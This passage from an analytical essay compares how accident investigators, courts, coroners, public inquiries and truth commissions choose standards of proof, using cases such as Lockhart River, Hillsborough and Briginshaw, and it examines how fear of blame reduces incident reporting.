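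The ATSB answered the first objection by saying that it had never meant the figure to be precise. It wanted a standard somewhere between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt", and used 66 per cent to indicate roughly where. It added that any standard requires someone to compare a likelihood with a threshold. This is a good reply, because a coroner who applies the balance of probabilities has to judge whether a likelihood is above 50 per cent, which is no easier.

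However, the bureau underestimated how much the exact figure matters. It first defined "probable" as 75 per cent or more, then lowered the threshold to match the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. It considered the difference minimal in practice, which is fair for one link, but over three links the combined minimum falls from 42 per cent to 30.

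The bureau answers the second objection by arguing that a higher standard for grave findings would distort its records. Suppose two pilots make the same mistake, and one crashes while the other lands safely. If investigators needed stronger evidence to list the mistake after a fatal crash, they would list it less often after fatal crashes than after harmless incidents. Anyone who later studied the bureau's database would underestimate how often that mistake kills people. This is a strong argument for using the same standard in both cases, at least in the database.

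The bureau also argued that its findings do relatively little harm to the people involved, because its reports leave out their names and courts cannot use the reports in civil or criminal cases. This is less convincing, because anyone who had followed the news could tell who the captain was. The aircraft had only two pilots, and the bureau's public summary gave their ages and described the captain's history of flying in this way. The bureau is already more cautious about findings on matters such as suicide or sabotage. It could extend that caution to any published claim that somebody knowingly broke the rules, and still keep a single standard for its database.

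CASA's complaint that the standard was too low is weak if the aim is prevention. The bureau replied that it does not look for causes in the legal sense and that a stricter standard would hide weaknesses worth fixing. CASA later accepted much of this, agreeing in its comments on a draft of the 2008 paper that the link-by-link approach was "clearly to be preferred" if prevention was the only aim.

CASA also doubted that the public would understand the findings, and here it had a better case. It said nobody can explain a chain of qualified links in a one-page press release, let alone in a few seconds of television. Its own chief executive showed how easily people misread such findings on the day the Lockhart River report came out, when he said he did not accept that CASA "caused the errors on the flight deck". The report contained no such finding. The ATSB promised to state clearly in future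 reports that a contributing factor is not a legal cause, but few people who hear about a crash on the news will read the definitions.

Some readers dislike the distinction even when they understand it. In Rail Express' *Report questions ATSB's intent*, Mitchell and Bisits, both from the rail industry, complain that the bureau looks for factors when rail operators want to know causes. The bureau ranks safety issues by future risk, which is probably more useful to an operator with a limited budget than a single cause would be. Such an operator may reasonably want to know which factor mattered most in the last accident, but that factor may not be the greatest danger in the next one.

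### Did the coroner reach a different answer?

Barnes applied the balance of probabilities to the same crash. Queensland's coroners still use that standard, as the Coroners Court of Queensland (2020) confirmed in a later inquest. He placed primary responsibility on the captain, but rejected CASA's claim that responsibility "started and ended in the cockpit". He found no compelling evidence that CASA would have prevented the crash by following all its own procedures, though he thought doing so might have lowered the risk. He therefore did not blame CASA, but still recommended changes to how it regulates pilots' training.

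This is very close to what the ATSB had written about CASA. Barnes and the ATSB both thought that better regulation might have prevented the crash, but not that it probably would have. The ATSB could call CASA's weaknesses contributing factors because it judged them against the next link in the causal chain. Barnes judged them against the crash itself, so he could not say that they had caused it. They differed mainly in the labels they used, and both recommended fixes.

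Barnes connected one of CASA's decisions more firmly to the crash. Modern terrain warning systems show pilots any high ground ahead on a screen. CASA had planned to require them from 2001 but delayed the requirement until July 2005, partly to save money for the operators of older aircraft. The crash happened less than two months before the new deadline. Barnes thought a working system would probably have prevented it, but he could not determine whether the delay struck a reasonable balance between cost and safety.

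Repairs did not have to wait for either set of findings. The investigation took nearly two years, but the ATSB issued ten safety recommendations before it ended. According to the ATSB's *About investigation reports*, the bureau still passes on safety-critical information as soon as it finds any. The 66 per cent standard therefore applies to how the bureau explains an accident in its final report, and need not delay urgent repairs.

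### Probable cause in the United States

The NTSB puts more weight on a single conclusion, the probable cause, which its investigators' manual defined as whatever conditions or events "most probably caused the accident to occur". *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the board by the American research organisation RAND (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), found that the meaning of "probable" varied with the severity of the accident and the publicity around it. In the most prominent cases, people sometimes took it to mean clear and convincing evidence, or even proof beyond reasonable doubt.

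One reason is that the board's findings affected legal claims. The board does not decide who is liable, but interested parties on all sides told the researchers that its conclusions provided a "roadmap to liability", and claimants waited for them before pursuing their cases. Airlines and manufacturers therefore had good reason to contest any finding of probable cause that implicated them. The researchers also thought that trying to meet a changing standard made it harder for the board to finish its investigations on time.

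Wanting more certainty about blame after a famous accident is partly reasonable, because a false accusation does more damage when everyone hears of it. But wanting more certainty before making repairs is a mistake, because the threshold for a repair, K/(eL), falls as the expected loss L rises. Suppose a change to an aircraft's design costs $10 million (K) and would prevent half the expected loss (e = 0.5). If that loss is $100 million, the change is worth making when the hazard is at least 20 per cent likely to be real. If the loss is $400 million, 5 per cent is enough. The worst accidents often reveal the hazards with the largest potential losses, so repairs after them are usually justified on weaker evidence.

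RAND's researchers recommended that the NTSB give a fuller statement of causation. The board still determines a probable cause in each investigation, according to the agency's *The Investigative Process*, and then presses others to adopt its safety recommendations. Because these recommendations are separate from the probable cause, the board can call for a repair even when it is unsure of the cause. But companies may pay less attention to weaknesses that the probable cause leaves out, as the ATSB found with some Australian organisations.

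### Two air forces

Military boards have chosen very different standards. The US Air Force's rules once required its accident boards to support their opinion on the cause with clear and convincing evidence. One board gave its opinion on the cause of an F-22 fighter accident in November 2010, but an official review, *Technical Assessment Report* (2013), concluded that the facts in the board's report did not support that opinion to the required standard. Even under a strict standard, a board that feels it has to name a cause may overstate its evidence rather than admit that it does not know.

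A Royal Australian Air Force board of inquiry took the opposite approach in its 2001 report on whether chemicals used in maintaining the fuel tanks of F-111 aircraft had made workers ill. According to the ATSB, the board considered and rejected the standards used in science and in criminal courts. Scientists usually accept a relationship only if chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 5 per cent of the time, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Both standards are so strict that a real relationship is likely to go unproven. The board thought that finding the link unproven would weaken its recommendations and reduce safety, so it chose the balance of probabilities.

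The board was right that a false negative could be very harmful here, since workers might go on using the chemicals. But its argument is a weaker reason for the finding itself, because how persuasive a finding would be has no bearing on whether it is true. A board that lowers its standard to win support for its recommendations also risks losing the trust that makes them persuasive. It could instead have reported how likely the link was and argued that this justified better protection. Even the balance of probabilities is a higher standard than necessary for a cheap precaution such as gloves or a respirator.

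## How do courts, coroners and public inquiries keep the two apart?

An air force board of inquiry can choose its own standard of proof, but a court has to use the one set by law. This is awkward when a civil court hears an allegation of fraud or murder, because the balance of probabilities seems too low a standard for a finding that could ruin someone. Under the Briginshaw principle, Australian courts still apply that standard but expect better evidence.

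### Graver allegations and better evidence

The principle comes from *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a divorce case that reached the High Court of Australia in 1938. Mr Briginshaw petitioned for divorce, accusing his wife of adultery. The trial judge said he might favour the husband on the probabilities, but dismissed the petition because he was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. Clayton Utz's *Administrative law mythbuster no 07* explains that Mr Briginshaw appealed on the ground that the judge had set the standard of proof too high. The High Court agreed that the criminal standard did not apply, but still refused the divorce.

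Justice Dixon held that the court must feel "reasonable satisfaction" that the adultery happened. Whether it should be satisfied depends on how serious the allegation is, how unlikely such an event is, and how grave the consequences of the finding would be. For a serious matter, he ruled out "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences".

The effect of unlikelihood on the evidence needed follows from ordinary probability. Suppose that before hearing any evidence, a court thinks it 30 per cent likely that a builder did careless work and 5 per cent likely that he deliberately set fire to the house. To bring the first claim above 50 per cent, the evidence has to be a little over twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For the second, it has to be more than 19 times as likely. The standard is the same for both, but arson needs much stronger evidence because it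 is less likely at the outset. In *Locke v Locke* (1956), another adultery case, the High Court of Australia repeated Dixon's words and said that this kind of unlikelihood was present in the case.

Serious allegations are not always unlikely, however. Lady Hale, a judge in the House of Lords, illustrated this in a 2008 child abuse case with the example of an animal seen in Regent's Park. If it is on the grass, it is more likely to be a dog than a lion, but if it is next to the lions' enclosure at the zoo and the door is open, it may well be a lion. She held that in England neither the seriousness of an allegation nor its consequences should change the standard of proof.

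The gravity of the consequences is harder to account for, because it has no bearing on whether the allegation is true. In the formula for blame, C/(B + C), a more harmful sanction raises the threshold itself. A court that followed the formula openly might require a probability of 60 per cent, a figure Stratton (2019) uses to illustrate a higher standard. Australian judges say they don't raise the threshold. They ask how good the evidence is, as well as how strongly it favours one side.

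Courts have a sensible reason to consider how complete the evidence is separately from how likely it makes the accusation. The tired colleague's memory of seeing the nurse at the cupboard might make the accusation 60 per cent likely, but the cupboard's log could move that figure to 10 or 95. If the hospital has already checked the log, the cameras and the syringe and the figure is still 60, little is left that could change it. A court that refuses to act on the witness alone gives the accuser a reason to find the log.

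Courts do not always maintain the distinction. In an appeal from Tasmania, the High Court of Australia confirmed that a spouse does not ordinarily have to prove adultery beyond reasonable doubt. But it left an exception for cases in which the finding would inevitably make the wife's child illegitimate. The judges were prepared to raise the standard itself in those cases because the harm would fall on a child who had done nothing.

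Australia's Parliament included a version of the principle in the Evidence Act 1995, and the courts have since applied it to killings in war. Ben Roberts-Smith, a decorated soldier, sued newspapers for reporting that he had murdered unarmed Afghans. In 2023 a judge found on the balance of probabilities that the most serious of the reports were substantially true, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2025. Graham writes in *Roberts-Smith v Fairfax Media Publications Pty Limited (Appeal)* that war crimes are arguably among the gravest allegations a civil court can hear. Roberts-Smith lost his case and much of his reputation because of the finding, but no court could have imprisoned him on that basis.

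### The coroner's two tasks

A coroner in England and Wales has two tasks, one concerning the past and one concerning the future. The first is to establish who died, and when, where and how. The hearing, called an inquest, is held to find facts, and the coroner may not determine the civil or criminal liability of any named person, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). The coroner or a jury records the answer as a short conclusion, such as accident, suicide or unlawful killing, or as a narrative of what happened.

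For many years the conclusions of suicide and unlawful killing required proof beyond reasonable doubt, while other conclusions required only the balance of probabilities. The difference caused a problem at the inquest into the death of James Maughan, whom prison staff found hanging in his cell in 2016. The coroner thought no jury could be sure he had meant to die, so he did not let the jurors return a conclusion of suicide. He did let them describe in a narrative what had probably happened, and they wrote that Maughan had probably intended to kill himself.

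His brother Thomas challenged the narrative and lost in three courts, finally in the UK Supreme Court in *R (on the application of Maughan)* (2020). The judges split three to two (Jones 2020, *Case Comment*). The majority, led by Lady Arden, held that the balance of probabilities applies to both suicide and unlawful killing, although Maughan's death raised no question of unlawful killing. The barrister Dolan (2020) observes in *Probably unlawful killing* that a family member's complaint about the standard for suicide ended up changing the law on unlawful killing.

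One of the majority's reasons was prevention. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *Supreme Court confirms the standard of proof for suicide AND unlawful killing* (2020) quotes the majority's worry that the criminal standard may lead to undercounting of suicides and "to lessons not being learnt". This is a good argument about suicide. Health services use the figures to decide where help is needed, and a standard that misses many suicides will mislead them. Suicide has not been a crime in England since 1961, so a coroner who reaches that conclusion accuses nobody of a crime.

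The argument is much weaker for unlawful killing, which at an inquest means murder, manslaughter or infanticide. The record does not name the killer, but if a patient died after an injection and one nurse gave it, everyone on the ward will know who the jury meant. The lower standard is also unnecessary for learning, because the coroner can already issue a warning on far weaker evidence as part of the second task.

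The better defence of the ruling is that an inquest punishes nobody, and that families deserve a record of what probably happened. A jury must still find every element of the crime, though it no longer has to be sure of each one. The coroner must also withhold any conclusion that the evidence cannot safely support. These are real protections, but something like the Briginshaw principle would be a useful addition where a conclusion points to one identifiable person.

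The coroner's second task is to warn others when an investigation reveals circumstances that create a risk of future deaths. The coroner must send a report to whoever may have the power to act, and the recipient has 56 days to reply in writing. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary publishes most of the reports and replies in *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. Under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, the coroner need only be concerned that such a risk exists or will arise, and think that someone should act on it.

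A coroner can report a danger even if it did not contribute to the death. If the inquest into the death on the invented ward could not establish whether the nurse had confused the two blue-capped vials, the jury might have to leave the cause open, but the coroner could still write to the hospital about the shelf. The coroner describes the danger and lets the hospital choose the remedy, because the hospital knows better what would work there and what it would cost.

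Coroners issued 654 of these reports in 2025, down from 713 in 2024, when the number had risen by a quarter (*Coroners statistics 2025*). They recorded 39,100 inquest conclusions in 2025, or about 60 for every report. The law firm DAC Beachcroft counted 142 reports about acute hospital care in its review *Future Death Reports 2026* (2026), its highest count yet in that category. These counts are weak evidence of whether hospitals have become more dangerous, because coroners differ in how readily they write reports.

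A recipient has to describe what it has done or plans to do, or explain why it will do nothing. The coroner cannot make it do more, and even a prompt reply does not show that anything has changed. Some recipients do not answer on time, and the Chief Coroner now publishes a list of them every six months. Health and social care providers face some extra pressure because a copy goes to their regulator, the Care Quality Commission, as DAC Beachcroft points out.

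The reports can also come late. An inquest took 31 weeks on average in 2025. If the coroner reports at the end and the recipient takes the full 56 days to reply, about nine months will have passed since the death. Coroners may report sooner, but only after considering all the evidence they think relevant to the investigation. The low standard is therefore most useful for dangers that the hospital has missed or ignored, because a hospital that has already seen the danger has no reason to wait for a report.

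### Inquiries that state how sure they are

British ministers can set up a public inquiry into the largest failures. Under section 2 of the Inquiries Act 2005, an inquiry has no power to determine anyone's civil or criminal liability, but it is not to be "inhibited" by the likelihood that people will infer liability from its findings. Air accident investigators work under similar rules.

The Act sets no standard of proof, so the chair of each inquiry must decide how sure to be before making a finding. An older law, which also set no standard, governed the inquiry into Bloody Sunday, the day in 1972 when British soldiers shot dead 13 people at a civil rights march in Londonderry. Lawyers for the soldiers argued that any finding of serious wrongdoing needed proof beyond reasonable doubt. Lord Saville and his colleagues ruled in 2004 that they could report a lower degree of confidence, provided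 they stated it plainly, had evidence to support it, and gave the people concerned a proper chance to answer.

Sir Robert Owen clearly separated two standards of proof in his 2016 report on Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer who died in London after drinking tea laced with radioactive polonium. Owen wrote that he was "sure" of a fact only where the evidence met the criminal standard. He was sure that Andrei Lugovoi and Dmitri Kovtun had put the polonium in the teapot. He found only that President Putin had "probably" approved the operation, which met the civil standard but not the criminal one. Using both standards let Owen include the finding about Putin while showing readers how much stronger the case against the two men was.

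In 2000, a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, of murdering 15 patients. Dame Janet Smith, who chaired the public inquiry into Shipman, concluded in 2002 that he had killed 215. She had a real suspicion in another 45 cases but could not reach a firm conclusion, and in 38 more she had too little evidence to form a view.

None of these differences mattered for the main repair, which was to death certification. Shipman had been able to kill patients and then certify their deaths as natural, and a single case was enough to expose that weakness. Smith proposed an overhaul in 2003. Despite the overwhelming evidence, it took until September 2024 for the law to require an independent medical examiner to review every death in England and Wales that no coroner investigates.

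Many readers will take even "probably" as an accusation, so inquiries rely on procedure as well as wording. Under the Inquiry Rules 2006, an inquiry may not publish any explicit or significant criticism of a person unless it has sent that person a warning letter and allowed a reasonable time to respond. The letter sets out the criticism and the facts and evidence behind it.

Lawyers call the practice of showing people criticisms of them before publication Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell. Government inspectors wrote in 1971 that he could not be trusted to run a public company, and he sued them for not showing him their criticisms first. He lost, but the practice became customary anyway. It catches mistakes, since the person criticised often knows the facts best and has a strong reason to look for errors. It also takes time. The Iraq Inquiry, which followed a similar procedure,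 took seven years, and critics blamed the procedure for some of the delay.

That delay is justified because it makes findings about people more accurate, but safety recommendations need not wait too. An inquiry can recommend widening an exit without criticising anyone in particular, so it can publish that recommendation in an interim report and send its warning letters afterwards.

### Published names and sealed lists

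Truth commissions, which investigate abuses after a war or dictatorship, face the same difficulty in a harsher form, because there may be no honest court to take over from them. El Salvador's civil war ended in 1992, and the peace agreement set up a commission of three foreigners under the United Nations. Its report, *From Madness to Hope* (1993), attached one of three grades to its findings:

- "overwhelming" evidence was conclusive or highly convincing;
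- "substantial" evidence was very solid;
- "sufficient" evidence meant that more of the evidence supported the finding than contradicted it.

The lowest grade is roughly the balance of probabilities. The commissioners also refused to base a finding on a single source. They named more than 40 people, many of them army officers, arguing that withholding names would strengthen the impunity they had been asked to help end.

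The commissioners also recommended barring the people they named from public office for at least ten years. Grading the evidence was a careful way to report it, but the ban was a heavy sanction, and they did not reserve it for cases in the top grade. In their defence, they had little hope that El Salvador's courts would ever try anyone. Five days after the report came out, the legislature passed an amnesty, which stood until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2016. For most of that time, the report was the closest the victims came to accountability.

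United Nations fact-finding missions now mostly use a single standard, "reasonable grounds to believe". Investigators meet it when they have a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would lead an ordinarily prudent person to believe that something happened. The commission on North Korea explained in 2014 that this standard is lower than criminal proceedings require, but high enough to call for further investigation. The International Criminal Court uses the same wording for issuing an arrest warrant but requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

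A standard that is right for starting an investigation is too low for publicly condemning someone. So in 2005 the UN commission on Darfur, in western Sudan, described the crimes publicly but put the names of 51 suspects in a sealed envelope, which later went to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. A suspect on a sealed list loses very little if the suspicion is wrong, so weak evidence can be enough to list them.

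A sealed list of names is the better arrangement if a prosecutor is willing to act on it. Without such a prosecutor, the list protects the guilty as well as the innocent, so El Salvador's commissioners had a reasonable case for publishing. Readers also learn more from graded findings than from a single standard. If a mission writes "reasonable grounds" every time, readers can't tell whether its evidence barely met that standard or left no room for doubt.

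### Hillsborough

On 15 April 1989, Liverpool played Nottingham Forest at Hillsborough, a stadium in Sheffield. Police opened an exit gate to relieve a crush outside, and more than 2,000 Liverpool fans poured into a standing area behind one goal (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). Nobody directed them away from the central pens, which were already full and had high fences at the front. The crush killed 97 people, the last of whom died of his injuries in 2021. Over the next 36 years, several bodies examined the disaster under different standards.

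| Date | Who decided | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1989 and January 1990 | Lord Justice Taylor's inquiry | None laid down | Main reason was a failure of police control; new safety rules for stadiums |
| March 1991 | First inquest jury | Beyond reasonable doubt for unlawful killing | Accidental death |
| July 2000 | Jury in a private prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt | No verdict on the match commander, David Duckenfield; his deputy acquitted |
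| September 2012 | Hillsborough Independent Panel | None; it published and analysed documents | Police had altered statements and blamed the fans |
| April 2016 | Second inquest jury | Beyond reasonable doubt for unlawful killing | Unlawful killing; fans not at fault |
| April and November 2019 | Two criminal juries | Beyond reasonable doubt | No verdict on Duckenfield, then an acquittal |
| May 2021 | Judge in the trial over altered statements | Whether there was a case for a jury to consider | No case to answer |
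| December 2025 | Police watchdog | Whether a disciplinary panel could find misconduct | Twelve officers had a case to answer for gross misconduct |

Taylor delivered his first report less than four months after the Hillsborough disaster. He wanted clubs to let fewer people into each pen and to keep the gates in the fences open and staffed during matches, in time for the new season. In his final report, he recommended replacing standing terraces with seats, and the top two English divisions had until August 1994 to do so. Clubs could start this work without waiting for anyone to decide whether any officer had committed a crime.

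Taylor still addressed fault. He called the failure to close the tunnel leading to the full pens "a blunder of the first magnitude", and he rejected the police claim that drunken fans without tickets had caused the crush. He needed to settle that point to choose the right remedy. The government was planning compulsory identity cards for football supporters, aimed at hooligans. Checking cards could have slowed the queues at the turnstiles, where a dangerous crowd had led police to open the gate. If Taylor had believed the police, he might have backed a measure that made another crush more likely. He advised against the cards, and the government dropped them.

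His findings about the police had no legal force, and the next official decisions did not follow them. In 1990 prosecutors decided there was too little evidence to charge any officer. The first inquest jury, which heard nothing about events after 3.15 that afternoon, returned a verdict of accidental death. Meanwhile, many people continued to blame the fans.

The 2012 panel had no power to convict anyone or compel anyone to testify. The government had set it up in 2009 to oversee the release of official documents. Those documents showed, as the earlier hearings had not, that police and their lawyers had altered 164 officers' statements and had removed or changed unfavourable comments about the police in 116 of them. Medical records suggested that as many as 41 of the dead might have survived with a better emergency response. Three months after the panel reported, the High Court quashed the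 1991 verdicts.

The second inquest came before Maughan, so its jurors had to be sure of unlawful killing, and seven of the nine were. The coroner had told them that this meant being sure of gross negligence manslaughter by Duckenfield, although their formal answer did not name him. In 2019, one criminal jury could not agree on that charge and another acquitted him. The standard of proof was nominally the same, but Duckenfield was now a defendant with his own case to put, and a criminal jury needs at least ten votes out of twelve. These differences make the results less contradictory than they look, but the families still had an official finding of manslaughter without a conviction for it. The only person convicted over the disaster was the football club's former secretary, who was fined £6,500 for a safety offence involving the turnstiles.

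In the 2021 trial, two retired officers and a police solicitor were accused of perverting the course of justice by altering the statements. The judge stopped the case because the police had prepared the statements for Taylor's inquiry, which was not a court and had no statutory powers, so misleading it did not pervert the course of public justice. No evidence, however strong, could have secured a conviction, because the law did not forbid what the prosecution was trying to prove.

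The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), came last. Its *New Hillsborough report* describes 161 investigations into 352 complaints and conduct matters. The watchdog found that the chief constable at the time, Peter Wright, would have had a case to answer for his part in trying to "deflect blame for the disaster". The BBC's *Six key findings in the police watchdog's Hillsborough report* counts 92 complaints that the watchdog upheld or in which it found a case to answer, while The Guardian's *No officers will be held to account for Hillsborough, says watchdog* (2025) gives 110. None of the twelve officers will face a hearing, because they had all left the police and the law at the time did not allow forces to discipline former officers.

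A case to answer means that a panel could reasonably find misconduct on the balance of probabilities, not that a panel has found it or would do so after hearing the officer's side. Some headlines wrongly reported it as a finding of guilt, including Inside World Football's *Police officers found guilty of Hillsborough misconduct escape justice*. This is unfair to any officer who had a good answer, and there will be no hearing at which to give it.

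### A duty to tell the truth

The families came to demand, above all, a law against the conduct that had delayed them. Andy Burnham, then an opposition MP, introduced a bill in 2017, but it fell at that year's general election. The current Public Office (Accountability) Bill, widely known as the Hillsborough Law, reached Parliament in September 2025. It would place a duty of candour on public authorities and officials. Those who know they hold relevant information would have to tell an inquiry or a coroner without being asked, and then give whatever help the investigation requires, with criminal penalties for failing to do so.

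According to the Ministry of Justice, the duty would cover inquiries that ministers set up without statutory powers. This would close the gap that ended the 2021 trial. It would be a separate offence for officials to mislead the public on purpose or recklessly, if they know or should know that their conduct is seriously improper. Families would get legal aid without a means test at any inquest in which a public authority is formally involved. The bill does not lower the standard of proof for blaming anyone, but is meant to get more of the evidence to the people who apply that standard.

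The Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a dispute over the intelligence services, which will also come under the duty, with a secure procedure for secret material. Lawless expected the Lords to approve the bill within weeks, but it has taken longer. Alton's *The Hillsborough Bill* (2026) describes the Lords' first full debate on 1 September and presses ministers on whether families will have resources to match the state's. UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* dates the latest text to 21 October. In December the bill was still in the Lords, and the legal charity JUSTICE was briefing members for the report stage, when they can amend it again (*The Public Office (Accountability) Bill*). JUSTICE wants the offence of misleading the public to apply even without proof of actual harm.

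### Quick repair and slow accountability

Between 1946 and 1989, four disasters at British football grounds each killed more than 30 people. There has been none since. At the earlier rate there would have been about three, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It is much harder to say which change made the difference, because smaller crowds in each section, open exits, trained stewards and seats all came in within a few years of one another. Since 2022, English clubs in the top divisions have been able to offer standing areas again, with a barrier at every row, which suggests the cheaper measures accounted for much of the improvement. In any case, spectators were safer in August 1989 because Taylor had not waited for the inquests or the courts.

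The slow search for accountability harmed everyone. Families spent decades disputing an official story that blamed the dead. Wright died in 2011, before the panel reported. Duckenfield was 75 when a jury finally acquitted him, and he too deserved an earlier answer. The high standard of proof explains only a small part of the delay. It may account for the acquittal, but it doesn't explain why statements were altered. The IOPC also criticises West Midlands Police, which first investigated the disaster, for an "inexplicably narrow" inquiry that missed the chance to expose the failings much sooner.

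The delay in assigning blame also delayed efforts to end the habit of editing evidence. Anyone who walked round the stadium could see the fences and pens, but the editing stayed hidden until someone asked who had changed which statement. Such a weakness is hard to separate from misconduct, and an inquiry that looked only at the stadium would have missed it.

Even so, Parliament could have acted before the full story was known. Taylor complained in 1989 that the South Yorkshire force would not admit any fault, and that its senior officers had been defensive and evasive witnesses. This was far too little to convict anyone of a cover-up, but it was probably enough to justify a legal duty to be frank with inquiries, which would have placed little burden on honest officials. Parliament has since allowed police forces to bring gross misconduct proceedings against former officers, but usually only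 within a year of their leaving, which would rarely help when a failure takes 23 years to uncover.

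## How does fear of blame limit what an institution can learn?

A law like the Hillsborough bill punishes officials who keep quiet, but it does not remove their main reason for silence, the risk that someone will use their words against them. Nurses, pilots and air traffic controllers have the same reason to keep quiet. If they expect to lose their jobs over an inquiry's findings, they report and explain less, so the institution has less evidence for deciding what to fix.

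Suppose the nurse on the invented ward picks up the wrong blue-capped vial, notices in time and puts it back without anyone else knowing. A report would warn the hospital about the shelf before any patient died. But if the nurse thinks a report has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a sanction that costs £20,000 in lost pay, reporting costs the nurse £400 on average, while nearly all the benefit goes to future patients.

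If the mix-up kills someone, the nurse has much more to lose, and a lawyer may advise saying nothing about how dark the ward was or why there was no time to read the label. The hospital may dispute any finding that its storage contributed to the death, because the family could use that finding in a claim. Airlines contest the NTSB's findings for the same reason. The investigator must then rely on evidence that does not require anyone's cooperation, such as the empty vial and the cupboard's log. This evidence mostly covers the last few minutes before the death, so it shows what the nurse did but not why. A report based on it will probably blame the nurse, and the next nurse will have another reason to keep quiet.

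Etsy, an online marketplace, describes a similar cycle among software engineers. After a company punishes an engineer for an outage, other engineers trust their managers less and leave out details. The managers then know less about how people really work, so hidden weaknesses stay in place and cause more outages.

Fear of blame also skews which incidents get reported. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), Danish air traffic controllers used to be especially reluctant to report that two aircraft had come too close if they were partly responsible themselves. A database of such reports will contain too many reports of broken radios and too few of misunderstandings, and an institution that relies on it may fix the wrong things.

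### Do better wards make more mistakes?

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, expected to find that well-led hospital units made fewer drug errors. Her 1996 paper reported the opposite. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, medical investigators looked for errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals over six months. They read patients' charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days, counting only errors that harmed a patient or could have.

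Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied. The units that rated their nurse manager's coaching most highly tended to have the most detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. It became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for differences in how sick the units' patients were.

She concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error rates, observed each unit and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who felt "like a two-year-old who had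 been bad".

The most useful check compares errors by how the investigators learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31, not statistically significant, for errors that also appeared in patients' charts. If the better-led units had really made more errors, more should have appeared in their patients' charts too. With only eight units, however, chance could easily explain the difference. The survey question closest to fear, about whether the unit held mistakes against people, had a correlation of only 0.44, also not significant.

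Edmondson accepted that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed. Her study is therefore good evidence that a count of detected errors is a poor measure of safety, but weaker evidence that fear causes silence. For example, if one hospital ward makes 20 errors a month and reports 16, while another makes 30 and reports 6, a manager who relies on the reports will reprimand the safer ward and teach it to report fewer errors.

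### Reports before and after a change in the law

Denmark provides a larger test because its rules changed twice within a few years. In 1997 the freedom of information law forced the country's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. Christensen (2007), who worked for the regulator, writes in *Learning from Incidents* that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

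In 2001 parliament unanimously passed a law to bring the reports back. Controllers, pilots and aircraft mechanics had to report incidents or risk a fine. Anyone who reported within 72 hours was safe from punishment, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing who had filed a report became an offence.

Reports from air traffic controllers rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after it, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). That comparison greatly overstates the effect of immunity, because the new system covered many kinds of event, including minor technical faults. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, which are more comparable, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Parliament had also made reporting compulsory, and Naviair, the company that runs Danish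 air traffic control, had set up a new investigation department, introduced electronic forms and briefed its controllers. Reports from pilots rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), but nobody can say how much of that increase came from the promise not to punish.

A change in the rules can by itself increase reporting. Reports from Belgium's air traffic controllers rose by 62 per cent between 2015 and 2016. *Safety culture*, published by the country's air traffic control company, skeyes, attributes this partly to a European regulation that lengthened the list of reportable events.

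In the Netherlands, by contrast, incident reporting fell after a prosecution. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet was taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and managed to stop. Prosecutors later charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' incident reports then fell by half, and the head of the Dutch air traffic control agency told the journalist Moxon that it was "still suffering". According to Flight International, a Eurocontrol official said reports had not fallen in this way across Europe, which makes a general decline in reporting a less likely explanation.

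The two sudden falls in reporting are better evidence about the effect of fear than the Danish rise, because neither the disclosure in Denmark nor the prosecution in the Netherlands changed what people were supposed to report. Both figures come from organisations that wanted more protection for reporters, and each covers one country without a proper comparison group. They still make it likely that exposure and prosecution reduce voluntary reporting, but they don't establish that it usually falls by half.

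Most other studies record what people say about their fears. *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* draws on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires with people in aviation, the courts and related organisations, and links tougher use of criminal law to less willingness to report some kinds of events. In 2022 a jury in Tennessee convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who had reported her own fatal drug error. Begley (2022), writing on behalf of American hospitals and nursing leaders, predicted a "chilling effect" in *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught*. Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) later interviewed nurses about the case for *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*. Interviews can show that nurses are frightened, but estimating how many reports were never made would require comparing the number filed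 before and after the verdict.

A few famous prosecutions may discourage reporting more than the actual risk of prosecution does. AIN (2025), an aviation news publication, counts 57 prosecutions of aviation professionals worldwide between 1956 and 2009, about one a year, but also describes a steady rise in legal action outside the United States. According to Shahidi (2019), who ran the Flight Safety Foundation, a Swiss court convicted an air traffic controller in 2019 over an incident at Zurich in which nobody was hurt, the third such conviction in a year. A controller who reads about three convictions may reasonably stop volunteering reports without calculating the odds of being prosecuted.

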